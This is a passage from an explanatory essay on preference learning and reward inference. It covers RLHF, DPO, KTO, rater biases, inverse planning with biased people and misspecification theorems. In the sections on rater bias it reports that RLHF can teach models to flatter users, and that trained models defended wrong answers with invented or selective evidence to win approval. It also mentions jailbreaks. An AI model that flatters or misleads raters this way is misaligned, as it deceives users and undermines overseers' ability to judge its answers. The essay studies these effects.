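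With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on a set of simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. People can easily recognize a backflip, though hardly anyone could demonstrate one with that body.

Policy training still influences the inference, because it determines which clips people see. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward network learned only from the clumsy behavior of an untrained agent. One Pong agent then learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, so its rallies went on forever. People therefore have to keep comparing clips while the policy improves.

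### Answers as paths

A language model writes an answer one *token*, or piece of a word, at a time, so an answer is a path too. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens. Nobody could compute a sum over all of them, but a person can read two of them and choose the one they prefer.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, describe the usual steps. Developers train a model on a large body of text, then on examples of good answers. For reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a reward model r(x, y) to people's choices between answers y to the same prompt x, again with the Bradley–Terry model. They then train the language model, usually with PPO, to maximize

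E[r(x, y)] − η KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term measures how far the model π has moved from π_ref, the version before this stage. The number η sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. The penalty discourages the model from writing gibberish that happens to get a high reward.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. The policy that maximizes the formula above is

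π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/η) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = η log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + η log Z(x)

Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. We can therefore adjust the language model until its probabilities, relative to those of π_ref, predict people's choices. ValueWalk uses a similar shortcut when it converts Q-values to rewards.

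Papers from 2026 still describe this method. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists comparison labels, the Bradley–Terry loss and the KL penalty as the standard steps. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the same sequence of comparing, reward modeling and policy training. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset is an example of a laboratory's comparison data. Raters chose the more helpful answer in one part and the less harmful answer in another.

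### Biases that need no planner

This method has no planner to modify, so it can include a model of bias only if the model changes how a person judges a finished answer. The simplest such model is β, which multiplies the difference in reward between two answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the common practice of leaving β out amounts to setting it to 1. Comparisons can't show whether that value is right, because the likelihood depends only on the product of β and the reward difference. A careful rater with mild preferences can therefore give the same answers as a careless one with strong preferences. To separate them, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* adds a calibration phase, in which people give feedback according to a reward function the researcher gives them.

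Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time, so the better clip has at most a 0.95 probability of being chosen, however large the difference in reward. Without this assumption, a single mistake on an easy question could greatly distort the learned rewards.

Raters also differ in how careful they are. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) gives each worker a β between −1 and 1, where 1 is a perfect rater, 0 is a spammer who answers at random, and −1 is someone who always tries to mislead. It estimates the rewards and β values together. These estimates are also ambiguous, because reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves the likelihood unchanged. The researcher can't tell from the data alone which workers are honest and which are misleading, and has to assume that most are honest. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise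 Comparisons* (2025) instead assumes that each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with some probability and guesses otherwise.

All these models describe how reliable a rater is. Ethayarajh and colleagues took theirs from *prospect theory*, the account of decisions under risk by Kahneman and Tversky. In this theory, people judge an outcome z by comparing it with a reference point z₀, and losses count for more than gains:

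v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for a gain, and v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α for a loss

In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the median exponent α was 0.88 and the median loss-aversion coefficient λ was 2.25, so a gain of $10 has a value of 7.6 and a loss of $10 has a value of −17.1. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) replaces the power function with a smoother S-shaped curve because the exponent made training unstable. It also gives desirable and undesirable answers separate weights. It needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer, which is easier to collect than comparisons. KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters.

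KTO is the most prominent use of a psychological bias in mainstream language model training. Evans and colleagues modeled temptation to find out what a person really wanted, whereas KTO trains the language model to produce answers with a high value according to the biased curve. If the curve accurately described a rater's loss aversion, the training would cater to it. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the term "human-aware" doesn't mean that a simple loss function fully captures human behavior. KTO's success is evidence that the curve is useful in training, but not that raters judge answers this way.

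Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a rater's answer but doesn't appear in the data, such as the rater's identity, mood or income, or the instructions they received. They prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to such data ranks the options by *Borda count*, the average probability that an option beats the others. In their example, a college admissions chatbot learns from its users whether to mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of the users are well off and value information about the grant at 0, while the remaining 20 percent value it at 10. Both groups value other information at 1. Mentioning the grant has an average value of 2, twice that of the alternative, but it wins only 20 percent of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

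One remedy is to have the reward model output a range of values for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that something hidden is affecting the judgments. On the HH-RLHF data, this revealed where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Penalizing answers with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. The method takes little extra computing, but when judgments differ, it can't show whose judgment is right or whether a bias caused the difference.

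According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), comparisons between two answers can't identify hidden types of rater, and researchers need rankings of three or more answers. For example, suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. If each rater compares one pair, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if everyone answers at random, or if the two halves rank the answers B, A, C and C, A, B.

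### From planning badly to judging badly

The comparison likelihood has no term for the biases that Evans and colleagues modeled. A rater who reads two answers doesn't choose a route, so there is nothing for a Naive or short-sighted planner to get wrong. Christiano and colleagues note that they left out discounting, which amounts to assuming that people don't care when things happen within a clip. They suggest that the program could also infer a person's discount function. Discounting would hardly matter over a clip of one or two seconds.

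When people face temptation, asking them what they prefer can be better than watching what they do. The person in the street example walks toward the café but gives in at the donut shop. Before the walk, the café is worth 1.83 to them and the donut on the way is worth 1.00, so if asked to compare the two, they choose the café with probability 0.70. At the donut counter, the values are 3.67 and 4.00, and the probability falls to 0.42. An observer who asks early enough gets the considered preference without modeling the temptation. But the likelihood has no term for when the question was asked. If the data mix answers from both moments, the time becomes hidden context, and the result depends on how many people answered while tempted.

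Other biases do affect judgments of finished answers, and the best documented is a preference for longer ones. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest length bias in its data, where the preferred answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length. Both can be true because training turns a small difference in reward into a large difference in behavior. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the longer answer an extra reward of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If η is 0.1 and the language model wrote long and short versions equally often before training, the formula for π* makes the long version e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the short one, so the trained model writes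 it 88 percent of the time.

*Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods of reducing the link between length and reward also made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts for which people actually wanted a longer answer. As with the donuts, the observer has to decide whether a choice shows a preference or a weakness, although here no planning is involved.

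Flattery is a second example. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's views. Training on such choices can teach a model to agree with people who are wrong. However, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that RLHF doesn't always increase flattery, because whether flattery rises or falls depends on the bias in the particular comparisons.

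Raters also can't check everything they read. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists preferring fluent wrong answers as a common error in preference data and recommends fact-checking and expert raters. Training can make the problem worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a finding that models trained with RLHF learned to defend incorrect answers with invented or selective evidence. People approved of their answers more often, though the answers were hardly more correct. An early sign of this difficulty came from Christiano and colleagues, whose agent never got past the first level of the game Qbert when it learned from real people, possibly because the short clips were confusing to judge.

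A noise parameter β for each rater doesn't solve these problems, because it measures how well a rater's answers fit the rewards inferred from everyone's answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, so checking whether they agree won't reveal it. If most raters like long answers, the program will infer a high reward for length, treat the raters who like length most as reliable (high β), and treat a careful rater who prefers a short, correct answer as unreliable.

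## Whether cost was the main obstacle

Learning from comparisons became the standard way to train language models on what people prefer, while models of tempted and misinformed planners remained limited to small mazes. Computing cost is the obvious explanation. Learning from comparisons takes one long training run, but inverse planning requires computing a plan for every hypothesis about the person. In the 14 by 14 neighborhood, inferring what someone wants takes five days if they don't know which of ten shops are open, and three more unknowns with ten levels each would raise that to almost 14 years. No computer could plan over the 10⁹⁴⁰ answers a language model could give.

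Other parts of the same arithmetic look manageable. Adding temptation to the neighborhood raised the computing time from seven seconds to 54, and code that ran a thousand times slower would still have finished in 15 hours. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues were already planning over more than 300,000 states to model real taxi drivers. Evans and colleagues could probably have studied temptation in a much larger world than a few streets of restaurants, at least when the person being modeled knew which restaurants were open, so something besides computing time may have held this work back.

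### Explanations that fit any behavior

Behavior may not reveal what a biased person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows the rules of the world and exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data or computing would add nothing. The observer has to split this behavior into a reward function and a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. The proof needs only a planner that ignores its reward function and always returns that behavior.

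The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations, but their main result is that this doesn't help. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

1. Take the shortest program that outputs the person's true planner and true reward function. A few extra lines can run the planner on the reward function, so the program outputs the person's behavior. Describing the behavior therefore takes at most slightly more than describing the true pair.
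2. Starting from the behavior, a few more lines build a worthless explanation of it. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with the planner that ignores rewards. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation, and assumes a planner that takes the largest immediate reward.
3. These worthless explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.

Under the first explanation, the person who sets out for the café and gives in at the donut shop wants nothing at all. Under the second, they want exactly to walk toward the café and then eat a donut. Both predict every step. Shah and colleagues also had to rule out a third explanation, in which the person has the opposite reward function and plans as badly as possible. Reversing two signs takes very little code, so a preference for simpler explanations can't separate a reward function from its opposite.

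Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is probably much longer than the worthless ones, because it has to include the exact strength of every bias. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present this step as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument, but the mirror image doesn't depend on it.

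"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want, or what counts as planning reasonably well, and that observation cannot supply them. People presumably share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

The theorem doesn't fully explain the lack of progress, because researchers didn't allow every possible planner. The list of planners in Evans and colleagues' program was itself an assumption about how people plan, and it excluded people who want nothing and people who plan to fail. Some ambiguity remained, as with the tempted café-lover in the corridor, but observing a detour could reduce it. The theorem doesn't explain why nobody tried the same list in a larger world.

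Known rewards also narrow the range of possible planners. Suppose an experimenter offers a prize at the café on some days and at the donut shop on others, and the person goes wherever the prize is. A planner that ignores rewards can't produce this behavior, and neither can one that seeks the worst result. This evidence applies to ordinary lunches only if the person plans the same way when there is no prize. Shah told Filan that some reliance on simple or reasonable planners is unavoidable, and compared it to the problem of induction, since nobody can strictly rule out an invisible god who will turn off the sun tomorrow.

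In an early online reply to Armstrong, Shah suggested two other assumptions, that people plan hierarchically or that they are optimal within the limits of their resources, but he found both unsatisfying and called them hacks. The second has done well since, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' agents with a search budget rely on a similar idea. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that it can account for human biases in general. It would mean treating each bias as a good use of limited thinking in the conditions our ancestors faced. It would also mean assuming that people's goals are roughly evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

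### Wrong models that predict well

An observer's list of possible planners can be sensible and still be wrong. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. An observer who understands the goal could predict all 100, but small errors about how the person pursues it could reduce that to fewer than 99.

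Suppose the first observer gives the boring task a probability of 0.99 every day. The probability of the whole record is then 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. If the second observer gives each day's action a probability of 0.95, the record has a probability of about 0.0059, and the goal is the better explanation. At 0.94, the probability falls to about 0.0021, and a love of boredom is the better explanation. A difference of one percentage point in the second observer's daily probability therefore reverses the conclusion about what the person values. A shortcut to the goal would expose the mistake, because the first observer would expect the person to ignore it.

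One objection is that in real life the details of how someone works would reveal their goal. Steinhardt and Evans accept this as reasonable but point to the history of language modeling. Linguists held that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted it better.

In the other main example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and leaves it until the last day. After six days of waiting, an observer who allows only for random noise is very confident that she doesn't care about the work. When she finally does it, the same observer attributes her whole record to noise and returns to roughly its initial estimate of how much she cares. An observer who also considers hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care. Observers have to consider the bias to get Alice right, and computing cost can't be what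 stops them, because scoring this example takes almost no computing.

The essay mentions computing only in passing, when it says that most work uses approximations. Evans had by then spent years building planners that need a lot of computation, so the brief mention is evidence that the amount of computing was not the main obstacle. The evidence is only modest because the essay was about wrong models.

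### How far a small mistake can spread

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if an observer assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be within any distance below 0.5 of the true one. They describe 0.5 as a very large distance, at which two reward functions are nearly unrelated. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about what the person's actions do.

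For example, suppose a person's discount factor is 0.90 per step and the observer assumes 0.91. Take a reward function that explains the person's walks to lunch, and add 910 for stepping onto a certain square, −1,000 for stepping off it, and −90 for each step spent waiting on it. At a discount factor of 0.91, the −1,000 comes one step later and counts as −910, so the additions cancel and don't affect the walk. The observer therefore can't tell the new reward function from the original. At the person's real discount factor, the −1,000 counts as only −900, so crossing the square would be worth 10, more than a meal worth 4. A machine that maximized this reward function with the correct discount factor would make the person walk back and forth across the square.

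Skalse and Abate also prove that under the noisily rational rule, and any other model where choice probabilities vary smoothly with rewards, very different reward functions can produce almost identical behavior. For instance, someone who barely prefers the café and someone who barely prefers donuts act nearly alike, but their reward functions rank policies in opposite orders. Confusing these two people would do little harm, so a large distance between reward functions is not always serious. On their measure, a wrong value of β is harmless if the observer knows the person's choice probabilities exactly, but with the limited data of real studies, overestimating people's rationality has made reward learning much worse.

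These are worst cases, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, look for conditions that exclude them. They begin with a worst case of their own. When actions vary continuously, then for any set of recorded actions they can construct a person who differs from the observer's model as little as one likes, yet whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The trick is to make the person oddly likely to take exactly the recorded actions and not others right beside them. They consider this unlikely in practice, and rule it out with a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Write the reward function as a list of numbers θ. The condition requires the log probability of every action to curve downward by at least a constant c in every direction as θ changes. Then

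E[‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π\* ‖ π̃)]

θ\* is the true reward, θ̃ is the inferred reward, π\* is how the person actually chooses, and π̃ is the observer's model of how they choose. The KL divergence is averaged over the situations the person visits. Halving it halves the bound on the squared error in the reward, so a better psychological model would steadily produce better inferences.

Their experiments were consistent with this. On small grids, they simulated people who either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or valued nearby rewards too highly, and the inferred reward gradually became less accurate as the bias grew. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate the players, then mixed its choices into the observer's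 model in growing proportions. The reward error shrank as the model matched the players more closely.

The test was easy because the observer had to infer only one number each time, the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, and because the improved model came from a copy of the behavior to be explained. A researcher who had to guess at the players' errors would have no such copy. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave the strong log-concavity condition mostly unexamined and assume that only one reward function fits the data best. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

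The two papers are compatible. The square with its 910 and −1,000 violates strong log-concavity because the two rewards can grow together without changing the probability of any action the observer expects. An observer who allows rewards only for meals would never consider such a square. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the reward functions may avoid some of their worst cases, as long as the true one is still allowed. Small problems with a few kinds of shop may therefore be safer than their theorems imply, and large problems where rewards can be chosen freely may be more dangerous.

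Ignoring bias can also lead to wrong inferences. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared simulated people with various biases. A bias sometimes helped the inference when the observer knew what it was. The harm from wrongly assuming noisy rationality was much larger than the differences between the biases. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a poor reward because the better one is out of sight, and the observer concludes that the two are worth about the same.

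The need to limit computation can also cause misspecification, since planners that use less of it are often inaccurate. Shah and colleagues concluded that they lost far more by using an approximate planner than they gained by learning the bias. A planner that used more computation would have avoided that loss but still needed the right bias, so their result supports limited computation as one source of error among several.

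### Too few long records

Inverse planning appeals to engineers partly because data on human behavior is plentiful. Steinhardt and Evans mention Facebook's logs, with trillions of data points, along with videos, history books and novels. But most of this data is not in a form that inverse planning can use directly. In a video of two pilots, for example, the program has to identify the actions, which may include a nod or a nudge of the controls. If someone attacks a pilot and he hits back by reflex, the program also has to determine whether his response is evidence about his values.

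Even clean logs mostly contain short snapshots of many people rather than long records of individuals. If two people do different things on the same day, it is hard to tell from a snapshot whether they have different aims or are at different stages of pursuing the same one. Companies that follow individuals for years see only those people's online activity. They may record a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or the internship that followed, which makes it look as if the student reads the notes for enjoyment.

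The amount of data needed is less of a problem. Picking one hypothesis out of the neighborhood's 375,000 takes at least 18.5 bits of information. A choice between two meals supplies at most one bit, so the observer needs at least 19 lunches, and in practice many more because choices are noisy. Another unknown with ten levels multiplies the computing by ten but adds only 3.3 bits to the information needed. The observer lacks varied data, and would learn less about temptation from a long record of lunches in the corridor than from a single detour.

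Good records seem to help. Ziebart and colleagues could model real drivers on a large map because they had records of over 100,000 miles of driving. But driving shows little about temptation, and recording someone's health or career in comparable detail would take years, and the person would have obvious reasons to object.

### What the researchers said

Shah's stated reasons for changing course have little to do with computing. He told Filan that he began the work on learned biases because he expected a superintelligent system to behave as if it were maximizing some utility function, so the whole problem would be to give it the right one. By December 2020, he no longer agreed with that motivation. He also mostly accepted Filan's defense of the noisily rational rule, on the grounds that a model mainly needs to give every action a decent probability and better actions a higher one. He added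 that the rule would probably still lead to the wrong answer when people make systematic mistakes.

Shah's other work took a similar direction. The introduction to his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment* says he was looking for ways to specify good behavior other than reward functions. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he describes his doctoral research as building systems that learn to help a user without knowing at first what the user wants. The TalkRL podcast later interviewed him about assistance and learning from human feedback.

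This account comes from one researcher, whose original aim was unusually ambitious. It is unclear why Evans and Stuhlmüller took their lunch models no further. They did not name faster inference among their priorities in 2016, though one priority they did name, more realistic domains, would have required it.

### Where the faster methods went

The explanations differ in what they predict would happen if planning suddenly became much cheaper.

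| Main obstacle | Effect of much cheaper planning | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | Researchers return to inferring what biased people value | Nothing else needed |
| Behavior fits too many explanations | More hypotheses, same ambiguity | Known rewards, or agreed assumptions about how people plan |
| Wrong models of people | Some gain from more accurate planners | Better psychology, or feedback that needs less of it |
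| Too few long records | Progress only where good records exist | Detailed records of one person in varied situations |
| Changed aims | Faster methods serve other purposes | Renewed interest in the old aim |

Planning did come to require much less computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' particle method ran 15 to 180 times faster per step than value iteration on their larger tasks. Its successors were mostly used to infer goals, such as which gem someone wants or which word they are spelling, and later to infer beliefs. Zhu and colleagues used nested particles to infer how forgetful a user is, with the goal already known. Researchers applied amortized methods to animals in virtual reality, drivers at intersections and an assistant that builds houses. In each case, the researchers wanted to predict or help someone with a fairly clear objective.

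There are exceptions. Schwarzer and colleagues inferred rewards from biased behavior, and Banerjee and colleagues inferred which hazards a driver tends to ignore, but both used simulated people. De Peuter and colleagues inferred utilities from real choices while accounting for the influence of irrelevant options. Their work is probably closest to the original aim, though it concerns single choices instead of plans.

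The particle method is a fairer test of whether cost was the main obstacle than ValueWalk's speedup, because ValueWalk's shortcut fails for someone who will give in to temptation. The particle method could have used a planner who gives in, but nobody appears to have published such a version in the six years since, so cost was probably not the only obstacle.

Computing cost may have mattered more than this suggests, given the timing. Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that learning from comparisons worked with human judges, three years before the particle method appeared. By 2020, researchers who wanted to teach a machine what people value could already use comparisons, which needed no planner inside the inference and could be applied to language models. Computing cost may have helped decide which method they adopted, and few of them had a reason to return to inference with a planner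 once planning took little computation.
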